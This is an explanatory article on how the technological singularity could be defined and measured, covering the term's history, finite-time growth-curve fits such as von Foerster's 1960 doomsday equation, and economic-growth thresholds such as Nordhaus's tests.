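# Defining the technological singularity in measurable terms: growth curves, death thresholds and failed dates

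## What "singularity" has meant, and what a measurable definition needs

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change, usually through advances in artificial intelligence (AI), exceeds people's ability to predict or control it. Writers disagree about what would mark it. Some expect software to improve itself in a rapid burst, some expect people to merge with machines, and others expect only a future too strange to describe.

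A few prominent people think the singularity has already begun. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) quotes Elon Musk, who said in February 2025 that "We are on the event horizon of the singularity", and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who said that June, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Neither remark includes a measurement that would distinguish being "on" the event horizon from being "past" it, so readers can't check either claim.

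### Where the word comes from

Worry about runaway progress is older than computers. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams extended the doubling rate of coal extraction into a general "Law of Acceleration", as *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) recounts. The word "singularity" came later, from the mathematician John von Neumann, but his use of it survives only in a one-sentence paraphrase in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary by his friend and fellow mathematician Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation about ever faster technology and changing ways of life, which together seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs "as we know them" could not continue. The sentence doesn't mention thinking machines. Just before it, Ulam reports von Neumann's fear that people might one day stop caring about science, so the break von Neumann had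 in mind may have been partly a change in values.

The statistician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

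Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, applied the word to intelligent machines. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry traces the modern sense to his January 1983 column in the magazine *Omni*. Vinge wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a kind of singularity, a change "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time" in the middle of a black hole. His complaint was partly professional, because he thought a novelist who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to slow progress enough to keep the world intelligible.

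Ten years later, in a talk for a NASA symposium (*Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, 1993), Vinge described the singularity as a point where "our old models must be discarded", and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four routes to it: intelligent computers, computer networks that "wake up" along with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He distinguished his idea from von Neumann's, which he took to be about ordinary progress, whereas for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), he said events beyond it would be as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm.

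The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the idea famous and also made it less precise. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he defined it as a future period in which technological change is so fast and deep "that human life will be irreversibly transformed". In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he still expected it around 2045 but described it as an event in which people merge with AI and gain "millions of times the computational power that our biology gave us". To use that number as a criterion, one would still have to decide how many people need the upgrade and how to compare the computing power of a brain with that of a chip. *The Prophet*, The New Republic's review of the book, called Kurzweil's Singularity "somewhat hard to pin down by design".

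### Three claims under one word

Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist, sorted these ideas into three schools and gave each a modest and a strong version.

- Accelerating change. Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. In the strong version progress follows smooth curves, and forecasters can read dates off them.
- The event horizon. Minds smarter than any human will make the future different in kind. In the strong version that future is completely unpredictable, because predicting a smarter mind's choices would take a mind at least as smart.
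- The intelligence explosion. Improved intelligence is better at improving intelligence. In the strong version each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, until physical limits intervene.

The modest versions support one another, but the strong ones contradict one another. For example, a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the long-running doubling in the power of computer chips, to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, is predicting what the second school calls unpredictable. He is also assuming that research keeps to a human pace after humans have stopped doing it, which the third school denies.

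Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, was more conciliatory. After years of collecting essays from both sides, he concluded that every careful account combines acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. But it is possible to accept some of these without the others. Eden's own example is the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects discontinuity, because on a cosmic scale the next step need be no more important than earlier ones.

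Each of Yudkowsky's claims could hold without the other two. Vinge described a case of acceleration alone, in which hardware gets faster and faster for decades, then levels off because nobody manages to automate the design work, and no superhuman mind ever appears. He thought people would remember this period as a golden age. A horizon could occur alone if engineers made slow progress for a century and built one machine cleverer than any person, but nobody, including the machine, could build a better one. People could not foresee what the machine would do, even though progress had not accelerated beforehand and no intelligence explosion followed.

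An intelligence explosion can also happen without the other two claims being true. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) points out that a self-improvement loop may stall well short of any ultimate limit because of weaknesses in the AI that started it or gaps in its training data. Software might improve itself very quickly for some months, then stop at a level people can still understand. Evidence for one of the three claims is therefore weak evidence for the others, and anyone proposing a measurement has to say which claim it is meant to test.

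### The borrowed mathematics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no defined value. Kurzweil's example is 1/x, which grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero.

A quantity that grows exponentially, such as one that doubles every year, becomes enormous but is still finite on any given date. To reach infinity on a particular date, a quantity has to double at shorter and shorter intervals, with the intervals shrinking fast enough that infinitely many doublings fit before that date. Kurzweil's curves are mostly exponential. He writes that "exponential growth does not imply infinity" and uses "singularity" as a metaphor.

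An exponential curve grows by the same percentage every year, so it has no special date. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that technology was reaching the "knee of the curve", the stage at which the trend becomes noticeable, but where the knee appears depends on how the graph is drawn or who is looking at it. Extending the vertical axis to higher values moves the bend to a later year.

Physicists treat infinities in their equations as a warning that the model may be wrong. In *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality*, the astrophysicist Hut (2017) gives the example of the early model of the atom, in which electrons circled the nucleus as planets circle the sun. Calculations showed that the electrons would radiate away their energy and crash into the nucleus in far less than a second, ending at zero distance and infinite attraction. Physicists concluded that the model was wrong, and quantum theory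 replaced it. Hut thinks that the "singularity" in a black hole is likewise shorthand for a core that a better theory will describe, and that forecasts of a technological singularity mistakenly take such an infinity literally.

Ord agrees about the infinity but rejects less of the model. An equation that reaches infinity at a finite date may still fit a real period of history better than its rivals until something outside the equation takes over, just as an exponential can describe the early growth of a population that later levels off. That seems the fairer reading, though it still means that nobody will ever observe the infinity.

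*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) distinguishes a weak singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a strong one, in which it approaches infinity in finite time. The argument for the strong version is that people don't have to agree on which level of intelligence counts, because a quantity heading for infinity passes every level. But infinity can't be measured, so anyone tracking the real curve still has to pick a finite value at which to declare a singularity.

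### A singularity that ended in 1918

In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2010) tests the verbal definitions by applying them to the past. He argues that the singularity was the industrial revolution and that it was "over by the close of 1918". By his account, it met each of the usual criteria. Technology grew exponentially, in ways that even geniuses failed to forecast. Human life, thought and ecology changed beyond recognition. Old limits of distance and time fell away, and people fused with machines. Vast, inhuman systems for processing information, by which Shalizi means markets and bureaucracies, appeared and drew in more and more of the world.

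The post is partly a joke, but it is hard to rebut from the definitions alone, because von Neumann's wording and Kurzweil's from 2005 both fit the nineteenth century well. A reply in The New Atlantis objected that a Singularity whose occurrence is open to debate cannot be the one "that its worshippers hope for". As a criterion, this would require everyone to agree that the singularity had occurred, so a single sceptic could keep the criterion from ever being met.

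Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, argues that no past transition was a singularity in the strict sense, because societies eventually brought each disruption under new norms and institutions. This criterion can distinguish a singularity from other transitions only in hindsight, since a mill worker in 1840 could not have known whether institutions would catch up.

Vinge has the best answer, which is that steam engines were not smarter than people. But Shalizi says that his markets and bureaucracies "are not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence", while one of Vinge's own four routes is a network that becomes superhuman together with its users. A definition that excludes the stock exchange but includes such a network needs a test of superhumanity, which the word itself does not provide.

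The dates are equally uncertain. The economic historian Brad DeLong, who cites Shalizi's post, divides the same transformation into two stages, from 1750 to 1870 and from 1870 to 2010, and so ends it 92 years later than Shalizi does. There may not have been a distinct break at all. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* describes two readings of economic history, as either a series of distinct growth modes, including industry, or a single continuous acceleration.

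### What an operational definition has to fix

An operational definition says what to measure, how, and which reading counts as yes. For the singularity that comes to six decisions.

A measurable definition first needs to specify a quantity and its scale. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly. Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure, the odds of beating a given opponent, and on that measure the same programs have improved exponentially. Whether progress is speeding up therefore depends on the measure used. Some scales even reach infinity after a modest change. If a system's accuracy on a task rises to 100 percent, its average time between failures goes to infinity, although it has only stopped making mistakes on that task.

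A measurable definition also needs a data source. Kurzweil predicted that the twenty-first century would contain roughly 20,000 years of progress, counted at the rate of the year 2000. No statistical office collects data on years of progress, and two people trying to count them would first have to agree on which inventions matter and how much.

The level needs to be chosen carefully because one that seems demanding can be easy to reach. Vinge remarked in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test then in existence. If so, a definition of superhuman intelligence based on such tests would already have been met that year.

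The time window sets how long the reading must last and the date by which it must appear. The cause matters because many things can change the same numbers. For example, output can jump while a country rebuilds after a war, and population can fall in a pandemic unrelated to technology. A rule that counts only technological causes needs a way to establish that technology was the cause.

Finally, somebody must decide whether a singularity has occurred. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) raises the possibility that if everything in a society sped up uniformly, people inside it might feel no change. If outsiders noticed nothing either, it would be unclear whether a singularity had "actually happened." A bet on the singularity therefore needs a named judge and a written rule, called a resolution criterion, before anyone puts money down.

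*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) proposes a test based on an elasticity, the percentage by which the speed of improvement rises when capability rises by 1 percent. In its model, if the elasticity stays clearly above 1, capability becomes infinite at a finite date unless an outside limit holds back the speed of improvement. The test estimates the elasticity over a moving stretch of data, subtracts a margin for statistical error, and counts as positive only if the remainder is still above 1.

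This gives a threshold, a window and a procedure that two people could follow independently, but the result still depends on which capability index they use. Chess progress that is exponential on the odds scale has an elasticity of exactly 1 on that scale and 0 on the Elo scale, where its speed is constant. Ord raises a deeper problem, which is that whether a curve blows up depends on its whole course, and slow growth in one stretch can give way to extreme growth in another. An elasticity above 1 over a few years is therefore some evidence for an explosion, but cannot confirm one.

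### Errors and delay

Even a complete definition can give wrong results. A false positive occurs when events meet the criterion but no singularity has happened, as with Vinge's PhD and workstation. A false negative occurs when a singularity has happened but the criterion isn't met. This could happen if a laboratory built a superhuman system and kept it secret, while the criterion relied on published economic statistics. Vinge expected the decisive step to come as a surprise, "perhaps even to the researchers involved", so this is more than a remote possibility.

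Measurement delay, the time between the event and the reading, also matters. If the change takes decades, as in Kurzweil's account, a statistic that arrives a year late does little harm. But Vinge wondered what the world would look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" afterwards, and on that timetable an annual figure is useless as a warning. It could arrive after the point of no return, the moment after which nobody can prevent the outcome.

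Reducing one of these faults makes another worse. Raising the threshold cuts false positives but misses more real cases. A longer window filters out brief spikes but delays the answer.

Calling a criterion's result false also requires an idea of what a singularity is that doesn't depend on the criterion. Someone who thinks the industrial revolution was not a singularity has to say that every criterion it meets gave a false positive, while Shalizi would call the same results correct.

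## Finite-time singularity: reading a date off a growth curve

The most literal way to make the singularity measurable is to fit an equation to the growth of some quantity and check whether the equation reaches infinity on a particular date. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. The data usually leave the date very uncertain, which limits how useful the criterion is.

### Why some curves reach infinity

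Call the quantity A. It could be a population, an economy's output or an index of AI capability. The usual equation for its growth is

dA/dt = cA^(1+e)

Here dA/dt is the speed at which A grows, c is a positive constant, and e measures feedback (it is not the 2.718 of natural logarithms). Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, g = cA^e. Growth is exponential when e is zero. If e is above zero, the growth rate rises with A, and growth is called hyperbolic.

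The date comes out most easily from A^(−e), which shrinks as A grows. Its speed of change is −eA^(−e−1) × dA/dt. Replacing dA/dt with cA^(1+e) cancels every A and leaves −ec, a constant. So A^(−e) falls in a straight line and reaches zero after A^(−e)/(ec) years, at which point A is infinite. Because g = cA^e, the waiting time simplifies to

T = 1/(e × g)

where g is the growth rate today.

A quantity now growing at 100 percent a year reaches infinity in 2 years if e = 0.5, in 10 years if e = 0.1, and in 100 years if e = 0.01. If e is zero or negative, it never reaches infinity. Johansen and Sornette (2001) point out in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* that any positive e, however small, produces a date.

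With e = 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes ten years, the next takes five, then two and a half, and infinitely many doublings fit into twenty years. With e = 0.1, each doubling takes about 93 percent as long as the one before. This shortening is hard to notice in real data, but the doubling times still add up to a finite total.

Curves with very different dates can therefore look similar at first. The table shows a quantity that starts at 1, growing at a continuously compounded rate of 100 percent a year.

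| e | Size after one year | Years until infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.00 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 2.87 | 10 |
| 0 | 2.72 | never |
| −0.1 | 2.59 | never |

After a year, the curve that reaches infinity in year 10 is only about 5 percent above the exponential, which never reaches infinity. Few measures of technology are accurate enough to tell the two apart. If a forecaster estimates e at 0.1, give or take 0.1, the singularity could come in five years or never.

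An error in g matters less, since halving g only doubles the wait. It is also easier to avoid, because two readings of A are enough to estimate g. Estimating e requires measuring how g has changed, which takes a longer and cleaner series. The formula also assumes that e stays constant until the singularity.

Feedback can also run through more than one quantity. Johansen and Sornette analyze a standard economic model with a fixed population, in which the production of new knowledge depends on existing knowledge, raised to a power θ, and on capital, raised to a power β. Knowledge on its own explodes only if θ is above 1. But knowledge also raises output, and some of the output becomes capital for more research. With that loop, knowledge explodes if θ + β is above 1, as it is when θ = 0.7 and β = 0.5. A forecaster who measured only θ would find 0.7 and wrongly rule out an explosion. The same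 arithmetic applies to feedback in AI research.

### The Doomsday equation

The best-known date of this kind came from population figures. In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*.

Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows growth, because crowded animals compete for food and attract predators. This assumption produces an S-shaped curve that levels off, which fits fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes. Von Foerster and his co-authors argued that the assumption need not hold for creatures that communicate. People can form coalitions, and in the extreme case the whole species acts as a single player in a game against nature. More people make a stronger coalition, so the growth rate should rise with population. They wrote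 the growth rate as a constant times N^(1/k), where N is the population, so e in the notation above is 1/k.

They gathered 24 estimates of world population, reaching back to the time of Christ, and left out any that seemed to copy one another. Then they used least squares, a method that picks the curve with the smallest total squared error, to find the date, the exponent and the scale of the curve together. The result was

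N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The exponent 0.99 is k, which makes e about 1.01. So each doubling takes about half as long as the one before, and the next doubling always takes about half of the time that remains. On this formula, as Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, works out, the population would be doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

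The curve was typically within about 7 percent of the estimates over some 100 generations. The authors calculated that Charlemagne could have used the evidence of his day to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They thought they could predict it to within about ten years.

Run backwards, the formula puts the first lone human about 200 billion years ago. At the time of the paper, astronomers thought the universe was about 24 billion years old. The paper reports this discrepancy and explains that the coalition argument loses its meaning for beings that don't communicate.

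The exact day, Friday, November 13, 2026, was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday. The fit gave 2026.87 ± 5.5 years, a range from spring 2021 to spring 2032. The two decimals narrow the central estimate to about four days in mid-November, including the 13th. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, explained the joke in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) and added that the science did not support such a precise date.

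### When the formula failed, and why

The formula can be checked against the actual population. The actual figures below are interpolations between the years in which the population passed each billion. Johansen and Sornette give those years up to 6 billion in 1999, and the mathematician Sarah Hart (2026), in *News just in*, gives 2022 for 8 billion.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Error of the formula |
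|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 7% too low |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 12% too low |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5% too low |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 13% too high |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 | 240% too high |

For about three decades after the article appeared, its curve slightly underestimated world population. The predicted and actual figures crossed around 1993, and the historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula's accuracy began to falter at about that time. For November 2025, a year before the predicted date, the formula gave a population of 179 billion. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) gives the actual 2026 figure as about 8.3 billion.

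The formula's failure was visible in the growth rate by the 1980s, but not in the total population until the 1990s. Between 1960 and 1974 the population grew by about 2.1 percent a year, while the formula gave 1.7 percent. Between 1974 and 1987 it grew by about 1.7 percent a year, while the formula gave 2.2 percent. The formula's total was still close in 1990 because the population had moved ahead of the formula in the 1960s and was slowly losing that lead.

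The equation for T shows the same thing through a receding date. With e at 1.01, the 2.1 percent growth of 1970 put infinity 47 years away, in 2017. Growth averaged about 1.5 percent from 1987 to 1999, which put infinity 65 years away, in about 2058, counting from the middle of that period. The date had moved about four decades later in 23 years.

This helps to explain why later researchers disagree about when the pattern ended. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska, 2025) examines the growth rate, g. On a hyperbolic curve, 1/g is proportional to the time remaining, so plotting 1/g against the year should give a straight line that reaches zero on the singular date. The paper applies this test to 206 population figures and finds that the 1960 formula describes about 290 years of the industrial era very well, and that a reversed pattern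 has held for the last six decades. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Victor Yakovenko (2025) instead plots 1/N, where N is the total population. This should also fall in a straight line, and he finds that the points leave the line only after 2000.

Population growth slowed because birth rates fell. By Hart's figures, women had five children on average in 1960, and there were 32 births a year for every 1,000 people. The figures are now 2.2 children and 16 births. The population took 48 years to double from 2 to 4 billion and another 48 to double from 4 to 8 billion, which Hart calls slowing down to "merely exponential growth". But the growth rate rose during the first doubling and fell during the second, so growth during the second was slower than exponential. In the equation, e was close to 1 for a long time and then turned negative, because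 the growth rate fell while the population kept rising.

Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. The equation does leave this out, but the article discusses it. Its last part calls for a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population steady, and calculates that this would require cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family. It lists taxes on larger families among the ways to do this. People later cut the birth rate by about that much, though mostly without the taxes.

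Demographers had objected from the start. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues recount that critics disliked the exotic forecast, the lack of a supporting model and the suspicious simplicity of the formula. The complaint about the missing model has weakened since. Johansen and Sornette describe one by the economist Michael Kremer, in which a larger population produces more inventions, better technology feeds a larger population, and output per person stays at subsistence. The growth rate is then proportional to population, which is e = 1. The model also shows that technology can keep improving without the population exploding if people take the gains as higher incomes and smaller families.

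Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues go further and suggest that AI's growth, like human population growth, would slow before reaching its singularity. The analogy is weak because population growth slowed as a result of parents deciding to have fewer children, and the growth of software has no obvious counterpart to that decision.

### As the date passed

By autumn 2026, the article was mostly a curiosity. The BBC called Hart on 12 November to ask about the end of the world. DeGeurin noted that many countries now worry about falling birth rates instead. *Science* itself published Javier Birchenall's comment, *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark*. Rocha (2026) writes in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that Birchenall credits the article with a new approach to modelling and covers both its successful predictions and its eventual failure.

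Rocha complains that Birchenall misses the joke. Rocha knew von Foerster, who had written letters supporting his graduate school applications, and had discussed the article with him. Rocha says von Foerster never believed the date, but wanted to show that a model with fixed rules is hopeless for a system that adapts, and to persuade people to limit population growth themselves before finite resources limited it. MacEachern also told Gibbs that he doubted the authors expected the end on 13 November.

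The 1960 paper largely supports Rocha's account. That support matters because a conversation recalled decades later is weak evidence by itself, and the author of a forecast has reasons to remember it as a joke. The paper's subtitle makes the forecast conditional on growth continuing as it had for two millennia, and proposing a peoplo-stat would have made no sense if the authors thought doomsday was unavoidable. The fit was still serious. The authors gave error margins for all three of its numbers and wrote that they could predict doomsday to within about ten years. The fairest reading is that they believed the curve described the past and hoped that people would make it wrong about the future.

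### 2052 and 2030

Johansen and Sornette, two physicists then at the University of California, Los Angeles, revisited the problem using population figures up to 1998, estimates of world output, and stock market indices. Both the population and the economic data led to their main result, a singularity in 2052 ± 10. Their method shows how much such a date depends on the analyst's choices.

The first three fits fixed the date by hand at 2030, 2040 and 2050, and all three curves captured the acceleration of the population. A later date fitted recent centuries better and early ones worse. According to Yakovenko, the exponents on the time remaining were 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14, so a shift of about 13 percent in the exponent moves the date by ten years. Fitting the date as well gave 2078, with an exponent of about 1.9.

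Next they added a wave to the curve, with cycles that get shorter as the date approaches. They had seen such waves in the physics of breaking materials and in the run-up to stock market crashes. The new curve had three more adjustable numbers, and its typical error was about a quarter of what it had been. The best fit now gave 2056, but a second solution gave 2079.

The ±10 comes from repeating the fit on eight versions of the population data: the full set and seven others with a few points removed or one added. Seven versions gave similar dates. The eighth, which stopped at 1970, gave a clearly different one, and the authors set it aside. Since the versions share most of their points, their dates should agree, so the ±10 is a poor measure of how far the real date could be from 2052. The solution at 2079 is well outside that range.

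A fit to the Dow Jones index, extended back to 1790, gave a date of 2053. The authors discarded most of their fits to the index because some of the numbers came out too large or negative, and kept five. The population and Dow dates also describe different events. The number of people becomes infinite in the population equation, while in the Dow equation the index is still finite on the singular date and only the speed of its rise becomes infinite.

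From that fit, Johansen and Sornette forecast that the Dow would reach 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026, though they warned that extrapolations close to the singularity should be treated with considerable skepticism. The index first closed above 40,000 in May 2024.

They knew that population growth had been slowing since 1970. They compared it to a spinning coin. In the ideal equation, the coin spins ever faster and makes infinitely many turns before it stops, but friction stops a real coin a little sooner. On this view, the slowdown means the change of regime has begun. They added that 80 years is only 4 percent of the period they studied. This is reasonable physics, but the transition can now take up most of a century, so the method loses most of the precision that made it attractive for dating an event.

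Yakovenko used data up to 2023 and got a date of 2030. He found that a hyperbola fits only from about 1700 to 2000, and linked its start to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. For the period from 10,000 BCE to 1700 he fitted a slower curve, in which the growth rate has a constant part and a part that rises with population. That curve reaches infinity in 3130. The claim about Elizabeth I therefore depends on the equation and the data. With Yakovenko's equation and data, her date would have been about eleven centuries too late, because the growth that brought the date forward had not yet started.

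Yakovenko also offers an explanation for why the pattern ends. On the hyperbola, the growth time (1/g) equals the time remaining until the singular date, so 100 years before that date it is 100 years. Eventually it falls below a human lifetime, and he argues that population growth cannot speed up much beyond that, because a lifetime is the natural unit of the process.

Yakovenko therefore forecasts a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, compared with a United Nations forecast of a peak in the mid-2080s. His formula produces this early date even though the population in his data was still rising in 2023. He replaces the time remaining until the singular date with the square root of its square plus 32², which never reaches zero. This number is smallest on the singular date, so the population has to peak then. The physicist Sergei Kapitza had earlier modified the hyperbola so that the population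 levels off and never falls. Yakovenko rejects that version because it requires growth in absolute numbers to be fastest on the singular date, but that growth has already passed its maximum.

The current world population of about 8.3 billion is already above the peak Yakovenko predicted, although the World Bank figures he used are slightly lower than the United Nations ones. He acknowledges that the decline could come a decade or two later than predicted.

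### A Tuesday in 2034

In *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (2026), a satirical post, Pedersen applied the method to AI. He collected five series: scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models; the number of tokens (pieces of text) a dollar buys; the time between major model releases; the share of code written by the assistant Copilot; and the number of papers about "emergent" behaviour on the preprint server arXiv over the previous twelve months. To each he fitted a hyperbola of the form

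y = k/(t_s − t) + c

where t_s is the singular date and k and c are free to differ from one series to the next.

He first looked for the single date that best fitted all five series together. The best date was always the latest one he had allowed the computer to try. Over a few years, a hyperbola that reaches infinity far in the future is almost a straight line, and straight lines fitted most of the series best, so the fit kept improving as the date moved later. A search that stopped at 2100 would have put the singularity at 2100, and a reader who saw only that date could not have known that the search limit had determined it.

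Pedersen then tested each series separately to see whether its best-fitting date fell inside the search range. Only the count of papers did. Its best fit was a Tuesday in 2034, which he reported to the millisecond, with a countdown clock.

Pedersen checked the result by dropping one series at a time. Without the papers series, the date jumped back to the edge of the search range. Dropping any other series changed nothing. Copilot's series had only two points, so a curve with two free parameters fitted it perfectly whatever the date. When a reader found that three of the exam scores were wrong, Pedersen corrected them and reran the fit, and the date stayed the same to the millisecond. The date came entirely from the papers series, one of the five, which measures how excited researchers are. Pedersen acknowledges this and concludes that it is people who are accelerating.

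Even the one successful series is weaker evidence than it seems, because Pedersen's test never tries an exponential. It compares a hyperbola only with other hyperbolas and, at the far end of the search, with a straight line. A hyperbola with a free constant c can match an exponential quite well over a short stretch. If the exponential grows at a continuous rate b, the hyperbola with the same slope and bend at a given moment reaches infinity 2/b years later. A count of papers growing at a steady continuous rate of 25 percent a year would therefore produce a date about eight years away, although an exponential never reaches infinity.

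The population data of 1960 could pass this test, because growth had visibly sped up over the centuries and no exponential fits them. But a good fit to past data did not guarantee that growth would stay on the curve. Pedersen gives a 95 percent confidence interval, which he finds by moving the date until the fit becomes clearly worse. An interval of this kind covers errors in the date but assumes that growth follows the hyperbola to the end, so it leaves out the chance that growth will leave the curve first. Von Foerster's ±5.5 years left out the same chance, and population growth had fallen below his curve within about 20 years.

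## Economic-growth thresholds

Economists who want to test for a singularity usually measure the economy rather than the machines. An economy meets a growth threshold when its output rises by a stated percentage within a stated period. An economy could reach such a threshold, unlike the infinite value at the end of a fitted curve, and statistical offices already publish the figures needed to check.

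*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017) explains why progress in computing does not by itself speed up the economy. The cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 percent a year between 1940 and 2014, but production also needs labour, energy and raw materials, and consumers "cannot eat the electronic output". Total output shows whether the rest of the economy has responded to the progress in computing.

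### Thirty percent in a year

The usual threshold for "explosive growth" is 30 percent in a year. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, define it as growth that brings a year's world output, adjusted for inflation, above 130 percent of the highest output of any earlier year. They wanted a rate about ten times what is normal in the richest economies, and the AI researcher Tom Davidson had already used 30 percent in 2021.

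The comparison with the earlier maximum excludes recoveries. Suppose a disaster cuts world output from 100 to 75, and a year later it is back at 100. Output has grown by 33 percent, but the year does not count because output is no higher than before the disaster.

| Growth rate | Example | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9% | US output per person, average over 150 years | 37 |
| 3.1% | US output, average since 1947 | 22 |
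| 3.2% | World output, forecast for 2026 | 22 |
| 20% | Nordhaus's threshold for a singularity | 3.8 |
| 30% | Explosive growth | 2.6 |

The first figure comes from a Dallas Fed chart described by Moneywise, and the second from Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026). Some forecasters use the same doubling times to define the speed of an AI takeoff.

Erdil and Besiroglu show how an economy could grow by 30 percent a year. They imagine AI that can do a worker's job on a computer as fast as a human brain, and they estimate that such a computer cost about $15,000 in 2023. In their model, an economy that can buy AI workers at that price and saves about a fifth of its income, as Western countries historically have, grows by more than 30 percent a year even if technology stands still, because it keeps turning output into more workers. They assume that AI can replace people in nearly every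 job and that its software is as efficient as the brain. They put the odds of explosive growth by the end of the century at about even.

A prediction-market question covering the years up to 2026, *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%*, uses the growth-based definition as its resolution criterion. It can be resolved using figures from the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) or the United Nations, though its author may exclude any source that seems unreliable. One commenter interpreted the question as asking whether the technological singularity would happen within five years.

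### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus defined the singularity as growth above 20 percent a year and looked for signs that it was approaching. His model has two inputs, labour and "information capital" (computers, software and similar assets). The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily producers replace one input with the other when relative prices change. If it is below 1, labour becomes the bottleneck, and better computers eventually stop mattering. If it is above 1, information capital earns a growing share of income.

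Growth in the model is

g(Y) = α × [g(A) + g(K)] + (1 − α) × g(L)

where g means "growth rate of", Y is output, A is the quality of capital, K its quantity, L labour, and α capital's share of income. When α is 0.3, capital that improves by 10 percent a year adds 3 points to growth. As α approaches 1, it adds the full 10, and K also grows faster because there is more output to invest. Nordhaus ran an example with fixed labour, capital improving by 10 percent a year and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth went off the charts after about 70 years. Wages did too, even though labour's share of income shrank towards zero.

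He derived five tests from the model and added a sixth for productivity growth that official statistics might miss. The table's last column gives the update, as of 1 July 2026, from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*.

| What should happen before a singularity | Nordhaus's result for the US | Stanford's update |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour is above 1 | Ambiguous: close to 1 | Dropped: hard to measure |
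| Productivity growth rises | Negative: it peaked in the 1950s | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | Positive | Strong evidence |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Negative: the ratio fell slowly | Dropped: could go either way |
| Information capital's share of all capital rises | Positive | Mild on two measures, strong on one |
| Productivity surges outside the computer industry | Negative | Dropped: hard to measure |

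Nordhaus projected the two positive trends forward to estimate when they would matter. In his example, growth passes 20 percent a year once capital receives about 80 percent of income. US capital's share was rising by 0.47 percentage points a year. At that rate, it would reach 80 percent around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to dominate.

He also tested whether consumers were shifting their spending towards the goods that improve fastest. Across 89 categories of US spending, the goods whose prices fell fastest took a slightly smaller share of budgets, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percent a year.

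Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, but he called his projections "a primitive exercise". They assume that computers will go on replacing labour at the rate they did before 2015. If AI becomes able to do most jobs, the elasticity could jump in a way that could not be predicted from older data. In *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion of the paper, one commenter objects that Nordhaus relies on a small amount of short-term data and a model with very strong assumptions. The results may also be stronger evidence against the model than against the singularity, which is how the economist Robin Hanson read an earlier draft in Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*.

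The Stanford lab's reason for dropping the capital-output ratio supports that doubt. Nordhaus expected the ratio to rise before a singularity, but the lab expects it to fall eventually, because each machine would produce more and more. The same change in the ratio could therefore count as evidence for an approaching singularity under one model and against it under the other.

The lab now follows 12 indicators, including interest rates and electricity generation. It compares each with the range of values likely if it had stayed near its 2010 level. A reading in the top 5 percent of that range counts as strong evidence, and one in the next 15 percent as mild. In July, two indicators were strong, four mild and six neutral, and the lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation".

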